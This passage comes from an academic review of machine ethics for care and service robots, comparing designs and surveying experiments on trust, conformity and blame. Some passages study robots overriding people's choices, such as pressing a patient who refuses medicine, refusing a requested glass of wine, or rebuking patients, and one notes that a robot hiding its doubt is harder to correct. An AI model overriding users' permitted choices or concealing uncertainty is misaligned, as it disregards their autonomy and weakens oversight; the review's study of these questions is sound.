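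A language model could respond to what Irene says, and in live consultation the robot would ask her why she is refusing. She might answer that yesterday's dose made her dizzy. With her permission, the robot could tell the nurse, who might skip the dose or come and talk to her.

How hard anyone should press her depends on the medicine. Nallur describes an early program by Anderson and colleagues that advised on a much more serious case, in which a patient refused an antibiotic that could save his life. The program gave his autonomy less weight because he might not foresee the consequences, and it advised the nurse to try again to persuade him. The nurse was free to ignore the advice. Nobody tested the program with users in a real care setting.

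### The designs side by side

The table covers each design in its basic form. Designers can combine them, for example by putting an action filter around a language model.

| Design | Whose values count | When it consults the user | What developers can verify | What happens in a deadlock | Personal data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action filter | the designer's and the law's | never | that it blocks every action that breaks a stored rule | the robot stops | only the facts its rules mention |
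| Simulated consequences | the designer's | never | that it picks the least harmful outcome it predicts | it may waver between equal options | people's positions and likely movements |
| Lexicographic planner | those of whoever ranked the values | before the task, if at all | that no plan it considered ranks higher | it may pick either of two tied plans | the facts its values mention, such as medicine times |
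| Language model | the developer's and those in its instructions | when its instructions or training lead it to | how often it chose well in tests | it usually picks something anyway | images and speech from the home |
| Profile-based negotiation | the users', within the designer's list | when they fill in their profiles | that it scores offers and applies its rule correctly | a fallback rule decides | both users' profiles and current conditions |
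| Live consultation | the users', as they express them at the time | during the task | that it asks when it should and respects fixed limits | a person or a fallback rule decides | whatever people tell it |

Giving users more influence generally makes a design harder to verify, because nobody can list in advance everything Irene might say. Profile-based negotiation is an exception. It applies a fixed rule to users' grades, so a model checker could in principle check every combination of grades. This would not prove that the grades still match what Irene wants this evening.

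### Whether robots should make such decisions

In each design, someone other than the residents also decides what the robot can take into account. Irene can grade people who need the toilet only if a designer included them on the questionnaire. Even in live consultation, a programmer has usually decided in which situations the robot asks a question.

In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a review of machine ethics systems that learn by trial and error, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) found that most papers don't specify who decides what is right. They list only two in which the user decides. They find this approach interesting because users can adapt a system to their own ethics, but warn that it moves responsibility from the developer to the user and that too much customising could make the system tiresome to use.

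In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) raise the more basic objection that robots should not have this role at all. They accept that robots will work in places where moral questions arise, such as hospitals, but deny that robots must therefore answer those questions. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is at risk of a heart attack, while a human operator makes the decisions.

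They also argue that machines which could hurt people need to be safe, not moral. For example, nobody has proposed moral reasoning for lawnmowers, because a guard over the blade is enough. Where a robot would have to judge what is good for someone, they doubt that designers know the answer. If an older person asks for a fourth glass of wine, fetching it may harm her health, and refusing may interfere with her freedom. They add that people could lose the skill of making moral decisions if they hand those decisions to machines. They call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, to protect the public while academics study the issues.

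Their objection applies to some of the six designs more than others. They define their target as moral reasoning "without the direct real time input from a human user". Profile-based negotiation fits this definition, even though it uses the residents' own values, because the robot decides without asking them. A robot that asks the nurse and does what she decides is much closer to Corti.

The main published reply comes from Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree that a toaster needs only to be safe, but argue that safety is not enough for a robot in three kinds of case:

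- someone will come to harm if the robot does nothing;
- the robot must weigh one person's safety or well-being against another's;
- safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine.

Both versions of the care-home case fit this list. A guard or sensor can't determine whether the robot should go to Walter or Irene, and a robot designed only for safety might keep pressing Irene to take her medicine. But Formosa and Ryan also require that leaving the judgment to a human be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. They rely heavily on the example of self-driving cars, which may have a fraction of a second to act. Walter's request leaves time to radio the nurse, so their argument supports letting the robot decide for itself only when the nurse can't answer.

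They think the robot should usually fetch the glass of wine, because we don't normally override other people's choices for the sake of their health. They also reply that moral disagreement doesn't stop people from making decisions, so it need not stop machines. That is true, but a family can question a nurse about a disputed decision and she can change her mind, while a manufacturer's choice may be repeated in thousands of homes. They take the loss of moral skills seriously, especially in care work, and recommend caution about which tasks people hand over.

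In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), several researchers who build or study ethical machines answer the objection, but they disagree with one another. Anderson and Anderson, who would leave disputed questions to people, argue that homes need robots because there are too few human carers. They would blame a machine's designers and builders for its wrongdoing. Adam Poulsen would give care robots limited moral freedom but always put safety first. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls but takes them back if the user is about to hit someone.

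Winfield, whose team built the consequence engine, comes closest to agreeing with the critics. He regards ethical robots as scientific experiments and is sceptical about using them in the real world. He called the proposed moratorium premature because only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed. Since then, language models have begun to plan robots' tasks. Such a model may weigh moral considerations even if its maker doesn't advertise it, so a ban on robots sold as ethical reasoners would not cover many of the robots that now raise the problem.

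*Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reviewed ten papers published between 2017 and 2024. Only Formosa and Ryan's openly favoured developing artificial moral agents, while two opposed it and seven were neutral. One reviewer selected the papers and left out technical work, so the count is weak evidence of what robot builders think.

The critics are right that a robot need not decide every case itself, and the care home should prefer a design that refers hard cases to the nurse. But leaving out ethical reasoning doesn't remove the moral choice. Without it, the robot would carry on to Irene, and Walter would wait because a programmer had decided that the robot should finish one task before starting another. Tolmeijer and colleagues make a similar point about proposals to stop machines from acting when people disagree about what is right, since deciding not to act also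 has a moral dimension.

Dignum and colleagues suggest instead arranging the surroundings so that the robot never faces the dilemma. A care home could use one robot for medicine and another for personal care. That would be expensive, but it would help Irene and Walter more than any method of ranking them.

### How researchers test the designs

The care-home case can show how the designs differ, but not which would work best in a real home. Researchers would have to test several designs on the same cases to find out, and they seldom do. Vishwanath and colleagues found that different teams rarely used the same test settings. Researchers generally compared an ethical system with one that had no ethics, instead of with a rival design. If the ethical system does better, that shows its ethical component has some effect, but not that it is better than the alternatives.

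The only kind of test that several teams had used was about sharing resources fairly, such as food in a simple grid world or water among communities. Other teams made up their own. In one game, an agent learns to play Pac-Man without eating the ghosts, which the researchers define as unethical. In another, agents must put rubbish in a bin on the way to their goals instead of throwing it at each other. Vishwanath and colleagues found it hard to see many of the examples as specifically about ethics, since they could equally well test safety or the learning of preferences. Their review covers only systems that learn by trial and error, so it doesn't show how often researchers compare planners or negotiating robots.

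Nallur found a related problem in the wider field, where many researchers give a system a dilemma and count the test as a success if the system resolves it in a particular way. By that test, a designer who thinks Irene should come first and one who thinks Walter should could both report success with robots that do opposite things.

A better comparison would need more than one measure. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) separates computational efficiency from normative and descriptive ethical performance. For the care home, a normative test might check whether the robot's choice follows from a stated principle, and a descriptive test whether it matches what people there would choose. A robot could pass the first and fail the second if the residents rejected the principle.

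The tests also seldom cover how users could change the outcome. Reiter and colleagues report that almost all systems are designed on the assumption that the user cannot influence the output, and that developers generally test prototypes in controlled settings. Such a test would not show whether a robot responded sensibly when Irene explained that her medicine made her dizzy.

Language models have been given many more ethics tests, but most of these make the moral question too obvious. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) cites a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who reviewed 69 papers and found that the great majority used ready-made scenarios with the morally relevant features already pointed out. Such scenarios don't test moral sensitivity, the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral question. The case of Irene and Walter has the same fault, because it states who needs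 what and how long each task takes. In a real care home, Walter might only ask whether the robot is busy, and the robot would have to work out that he needs the toilet before any of these designs could weigh his request.

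## Experiments with people

Written cases like the one about Irene and Walter also don't show how people react when a robot acts on a value in front of them. Researchers have studied these reactions by presenting people with a robot, or a simulated one on a screen, and recording whether they trust, follow or blame it. In some experiments software decided what the robot did, while in others the researchers scripted the robot or operated it from out of sight. Experiments with scripted or hidden control can show how people respond to a behaviour, but not whether software could produce that behaviour when it was needed.

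### Learning a player's priorities

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat and Shi (2023) tested software that learned how much its user cared about safety compared with speed. In a computer game, 54 University of Michigan students searched a town for gunmen, with 40 sites in each mission. Before each site, a drone estimated the chance of a threat, and an agent recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first, but the player made the final decision. The robot took about 15 seconds to deploy, while a player who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health.

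The agent assumed that each player valued an outcome as

$$R = -w\,h - (1-w)\,c$$

where $h$ is the health lost, $c$ is the time lost, and $w$ is how much the player cares about health. To estimate $w$, it watched what the player did with its advice. It assumed that the player would follow a recommendation with probability

$$P = t + (1-t)\,q$$

where $t$ is the player's trust in the agent, from 0 to 1, and $q$ is the probability that the player would have made the same choice without any advice.

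Under this model, the agent learns more from a player who rejects its advice than from one who follows it. An invented example shows why. Its penalties come from a related simulation in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), where deploying the armoured robot and meeting a gunman without it each carry a 10-point penalty. Suppose the agent thinks $w$ is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, trust is 0.5, and the chance of a threat is 40%. The agent recommends going straight in. If the player agrees, the probability that $w$ is 0.8 falls only from 50% to 38%, because even a cautious player might have agreed out of trust. If the player sends the armoured robot anyway, it rises above 99%.

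Each student played three missions, with a different version of the agent each time. One version used fixed weights and assumed that the player shared them. Another learned the player's weights and used them to predict the player's reactions, but still based its advice on its own weights. A third adopted the player's weights.

Bhat and Shi ran the experiment twice. For the first 30 students, the learning versions started from an estimate based on earlier players from the same population. For the other 24, these versions started by treating every value of $w$ as equally likely.

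| | Fixed weights | Learned but did not adopt the player's weights | Adopted the player's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good starting estimate: average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Good starting estimate: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| No starting information: average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| No starting information: recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |

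Adopting the player's weights clearly increased trust when the agent started with no information. Players also felt less frustrated and thought they had done better. Their actual scores, which combined remaining health and time according to each player's stated priorities, did not differ significantly.

When the robot started with a good estimate, adapting to each player brought no benefit. Players were less willing to rely on the version that adapted to them than on the one that never learned. Bhat and Shi suggest this may be because adapting made the robot less predictable. So an average profile can serve people well if they largely agree, as these students did in caring more about health than time. It would probably work less well for deciding who goes first at an elevator, where people's priorities differ more. The students were also trading off their own imaginary health and time, so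 nobody else bore the consequences of their choices.

Bhat and colleagues' simulation illustrates that trust is an imperfect measure of good advice. If a simulated person's values differed from the agent's, trust fell mainly when threats were common. But when both were extremely cautious, trust was generally low even though their values matched. This was because the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and using the armoured robot seemed like a waste of time at a site with no gunman. A care robot that stopped to check on Walter and found him comfortable might lose Irene's trust in the same way, even if checking was the right decision.

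### Explaining in order to learn

In Bhat and Shi's game, the agent gave advice without explaining it. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help robots learn what a person wants. In its browser game, 135 participants each commanded three simulated scouts that had to cross an unknown map. The possible goals were to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore, and collect resources. The researchers told each participant, but not the scouts, how important each goal was as a percentage.

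The scouts proposed routes, and the participant accepted or rejected each one. The software then updated its estimate of the participant's priorities. It assumed that people are more likely to accept a route that fits their priorities, and that they are trying to teach, so they choose the reply that would do most to correct the scouts' estimate. For example, if the scouts had badly underestimated the importance of time, a helpful participant would reject a slow route, so accepting one suggests that the scouts hadn't made that mistake.

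Yuan and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 45. The first group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a short reason for each proposal, such as saving time. The third saw a fuller explanation, including what the route would sacrifice and how the scouts' estimate of the participant's priorities was changing.

The researchers compared the scouts' ranking of the goals with the true one using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The scouts learned rather little without explanations, with a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation was about 0.4 with short explanations and 0.5 with full ones. Leaving aside ties, this means the scouts put about 60%, 70% and 75% of the pairs of goals in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

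The learning software was the same in every group, so the explanations must have helped by improving people's replies. This is a good reason for a robot to include an explanation when it asks a question. A robot that asks Walter whether he can wait may get a more useful answer if it adds that it is delivering medicine and will be back in six minutes. The fuller explanations also gave participants a more accurate idea of what the scouts believed, but they did not clearly improve the scouts' learning more than short ones did.

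Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, despite the difference in understanding. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts always reached their destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake, so participants may have trusted them regardless. Following bad advice could hurt Bhat and Shi's players, which may be why a mismatch in values affected their trust more, but the two games differ in too many other ways to be sure.

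The participants also had an easier task than a robot's user would, because their priorities were shown on the screen. The experiment tested whether people can communicate priorities they already know. Alice would first have to work out how much she cares about letting an elderly stranger go ahead.

### A robot that only seems to understand values

A robot can also talk about values without inferring anything. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) used scripted robots to test whether such talk makes people more likely to follow a robot's opinion. Seventeen students and researchers at Ghent University each sat at a desk between two Furhat robots, which are mechanical heads with projected faces.

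In each of 21 trials, the participant looked at a set of pictures and chose which of two words described it better. Both robots then gave their answers, and the participant could keep or change their first answer. To avoid questions with an obvious right answer, the researchers had first surveyed other people online and kept the picture sets that both words seemed to fit about equally well.

In a separate task, each robot described some pictures aloud. The supposedly value-aware robot connected them with human experience. When it described a picture of a parent and child, for example, it said how wonderful it was to have someone to take care of you. The other robot described how the pictures looked, mentioning details such as the pastel colours.

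After the researchers explained value awareness, 14 of the 17 participants correctly identified the robot that was supposed to have it. Participants also rated that robot as more loyal and looked at it more than at the other robot while it was describing a picture. But they gave the two robots the same average rating for care, which is odd because only one of them had talked about looking after people.

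They did not follow the value-aware robot more. The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Pusceddu and colleagues published.

| Who disagreed with the participant | Trials | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 87 | 0 |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Both robots | 66 | 15 (22.7%) |

The comparison between the robots is based on only four changed answers, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The effect of facing two robots is much clearer. When both disagreed with them, participants changed their answer in almost a quarter of trials and took about 1.4 seconds longer to decide than when only one robot disagreed. However, all the trials came from 17 people, and a few who gave way easily could account for many of the changes. Other experiments on whether adults conform to groups of robots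 have had mixed results.

Pusceddu and colleagues warn that people could use robots to manipulate users, but they also suggest that a robot's disagreement could make someone think again before falling for a scam. The finding also matters for negotiating robots. If Alice's robot and Bob's robot both told Alice to wait, she might give way because the robots agreed with each other rather than because she thought waiting was right. A designer could reduce that pressure by having only her own robot speak to her and letting her object before it acts.

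Pusceddu and colleagues also describe a study in which people interacted with the humanoid robot iCub as it violated privacy, freedom or social norms. People found breaches of social norms the least acceptable and objected only moderately to breaches of privacy. That ordering could mislead someone designing a robot for a nursing home, where a resident may expect it to keep her secrets. In earlier focus groups, Abbo and Belpaeme found that people were largely unaware that a robot's behaviour might conflict with their values, and so did not worry about it. People who have never considered this may struggle to fill in an ethical profile.

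### Blame for everyday decisions

People may care more about a robot's values once it has made a decision they dislike. Wächter and Lindner (2018), in *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, had 30 students talk with Immanuel, a 3D-printed humanoid head, about decisions that its robot "colleagues" had supposedly faced. An experimenter sitting behind the participant chose each recorded line Immanuel spoke, so the robot did no ethical reasoning during the conversations.

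Immanuel described four dilemmas. For each one, students said what the colleague should do, heard what it had done, and explained whether that was morally wrong. They then rated how much blame the colleague deserved, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100 in the table. Each student heard about only one decision per dilemma.

| Dilemma | First option (median blame) | Second option (median blame) | Preferred the first option |
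|---|---|---|---|
| An elderly man with a weak heart will not exercise | Tell him a lie that would motivate him (35) | Do not lie (10) | 16 of 30 |
| A child wants to watch a film that the parent has forbidden | Allow it (80) | Forbid it (0) | 2 of 30 |
| A cashier gives the robot €10 too much change | Donate it to an orphanage (70) | Give it back (0) | 3 of 30 |
| A runaway train is about to kill four miners | Divert it, killing one other miner (30) | Do not divert it (50) | 24 of 30 |

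Only the differences for the film and the change were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In those two cases, participants had a clear idea of what the robot should do and blamed it when it did otherwise. In the other two, blame did not depend on whether the robot did what they wanted. The students' reasons also varied by case. They often counted lives when discussing the train, but nobody defended the film by saying it would make the child happier. The most common argument about the film was that the robot should follow its instructions. As in the ACCOMPANY focus groups, some participants looked for a way out of the dilemma, such as contacting the parent or finding another way to motivate the man.

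Wächter and Lindner then calculated how much blame three hypothetical robots would receive if each followed a different ethical theory in all four dilemmas. They added up the median ratings and got 215 for a utilitarian robot, 60 for a rule-following one, and 40 to 65 for one that ranked Schwartz's basic values. They concluded that rules or values may suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation.

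That conclusion depends on how Wächter and Lindner decided what a utilitarian would do. They assumed a utilitarian robot would allow the film and donate the change, and those two choices account for 150 of its 215 points. But a utilitarian could easily forbid the film because it might upset the child and damage the parent's trust, and could return the money because the cashier would have to make up the loss. With those choices, the utilitarian robot's total would be 65, about the same as the others'. The robot that ranked values also had an advantage, because they derived its ranking from the same blame ratings they used to score it. The ratings are therefore better evidence about particular choices than about ethical theories.

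The study compared only robots' decisions, so it doesn't show whether people blame robots and humans differently. Wächter and Lindner describe an online experiment by Bertram Malle and colleagues that compared the two, using a written train dilemma and drawings. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for failing to divert the train than for diverting it, but the reverse was true for a human and a humanoid robot. Wächter and Lindner found no clear difference between the two choices for their humanoid robots, but they had only 30 participants and used a conversation instead of drawings, so their result is not a direct test of Malle's.

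In one reported study, a robot explained its decision in a version of the trolley problem and sounded either certain or uncertain. People who didn't already know the problem blamed the uncertain robot more. This could discourage designers from letting robots admit doubt, although users have less reason to correct a robot that hides its doubt.

### Intervening between a patient and a caregiver

A robot can also blame people by criticising them. Arkin's group made this possible when it adapted its ethical governor for people with Parkinson's disease. The disease can weaken the muscles of the face, so a caregiver may misread a patient's blank expression and treat the patient badly. *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships* describes a robot that Shim and Arkin designed to protect the dignity of both people when they meet.

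Unlike the military governor, which checked the robot's own actions, this governor checks what a patient and caregiver do. It combines what the robot perceives with stored information about them, and compares the result with rules for acceptable behaviour (Shim, Arkin and Pettinati, 2017, *Intervening Ethical Governor*). If someone breaks a rule, the robot responds with words and gestures. *Could your next doctor's appointment be mediated by a robot?* (Torres, 2017) describes rules for anger, silence and safety, which rely on how loudly people speak, what they say and where they are. If a patient who can't open a pill bottle gets loud, the robot suggests calming down. If the patient leaves the room, the robot waves its hands and asks them to come back.

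Such rules can miss what a person needs. In the pill bottle example, the robot can detect a raised voice, but the patient needs help with the bottle, and asking them to calm down could make matters worse. A false alarm is also more hurtful here than in the original governor. Wrongly blocking the robot's own action may keep it from doing something useful, but a false alarm here means correcting a person who has done nothing wrong.

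Shim and colleagues staged scenes in which the rule-based software, rather than an operator, controlled a humanoid robot. They showed videos of the scenes to people aged 60 or over (nine, according to Torres) and interviewed them about the robot's behaviour. The interviewees liked the idea of a robot that put safety first, but they objected to its commanding, critical tone. One said of a robot that told him to calm down, "I'd smack him." They also worried about privacy and asked whether both people would have to consent to the robot's presence. None of them wanted it to have the authority to judge patients or make them feel blamed.

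The reactions of nine people to acted scenes cannot show how patients would feel about a mediator in their own appointments, but their objections are specific enough for a designer to act on. The objections also fit the earlier finding that people dislike a rebuke too harsh for the offence. In a related project, *Reactions of People with Parkinson's Disease to a Robot Interviewer*, Briggs, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen (2014) had patients discuss their health with a robot and with a human, then asked for their opinions. These patients dealt with a robot themselves, but it interviewed them and did not mediate.

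### Waiting while a robot helps someone else

The robots that negotiate or switch between users raise a different problem, because one person has to accept a delay for another's benefit. Carter, Hiatt and Rosenthal (2022), in *You're delaying my task?!*, studied how a robot's task order and motive affect people's perceptions of it. Both matter for self-negotiation. When Bob interrupts Alice, her robot could leave at once or finish taking her to the bathroom first, with or without giving her a reason.

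Memon et al. and Reichert et al. tested their robots on invented users, so their results can't show how people feel when they lose a negotiation. To find out, researchers would need to have real people fill in profiles and then lose the use of a robot or elevator because of their answers. They could compare these people with others who lost under a first-come, first-served rule and waited equally long. If those who lost the negotiation found the result no fairer than the others did, they would have given up private information without finding the delay easier to accept. Researchers could also let everyone revise their profiles afterwards. If many people then gave other people's needs lower grades, that would suggest their original answers did not reflect what they were willing to give up.

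### Evidence by setting

The table sorts the main tests by design and setting, with the number of participants in brackets where known. It includes studies described in earlier sections, such as those of explanations and refusals. A dash means that none of these studies fits there, although others may exist.

The table lists no experiments in homes or care settings. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) came close with a long-term field study of older adults, but it examined emotional deception and attachment, not how a robot chooses between values. For consequence engines and profile-based negotiation, the table lists only tests that used simulations, invented users or robots standing in for people. People have judged action filters, planners and language models from stories, pictures or videos, but none of the listed studies involved live encounters with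 them.

| Design | Simulation, invented users or robots playing people | Stories, pictures, videos or interviews | Live encounter | Use in homes or care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action filters | Arkin's military governor; Batzorig and colleagues | Shim, Arkin and Pettinati (9) | — | — |
| Consequence engines | Winfield and colleagues; Vanderelst and Winfield | — | — | — |
| Planners and learned principles | Svegliato and colleagues | Anderson and Anderson (5 ethicists); Moon's elevator survey (8) | — | — |
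| Language models | Han and colleagues; Ng and Kasneci | Sethuraman and colleagues (24) | — | — |
| Learning priorities from a user's choices | Bhat and colleagues | — | Bhat and Shi (54, on screen); Yuan and colleagues (135, on screen) | — |
| Profile-based negotiation | Memon and colleagues; Reichert and colleagues | — | — | — |
| Live consultation | Kuzmenko and Shvai | Krarup and colleagues (245); Jackson and Williams (80); Kuzmenko and Shvai (54) | Soda-can experiments, with a hidden operator; Fuster Pala and colleagues, with bargaining over work | — |
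| Scripted or remotely operated robots that discuss values | — | — | Pusceddu and colleagues (17); Wächter and Lindner (30) | — |
| No working robot, only people's views about one | — | Draper and Sorell (123); Zhong and Schmiedel (23) | — | — |
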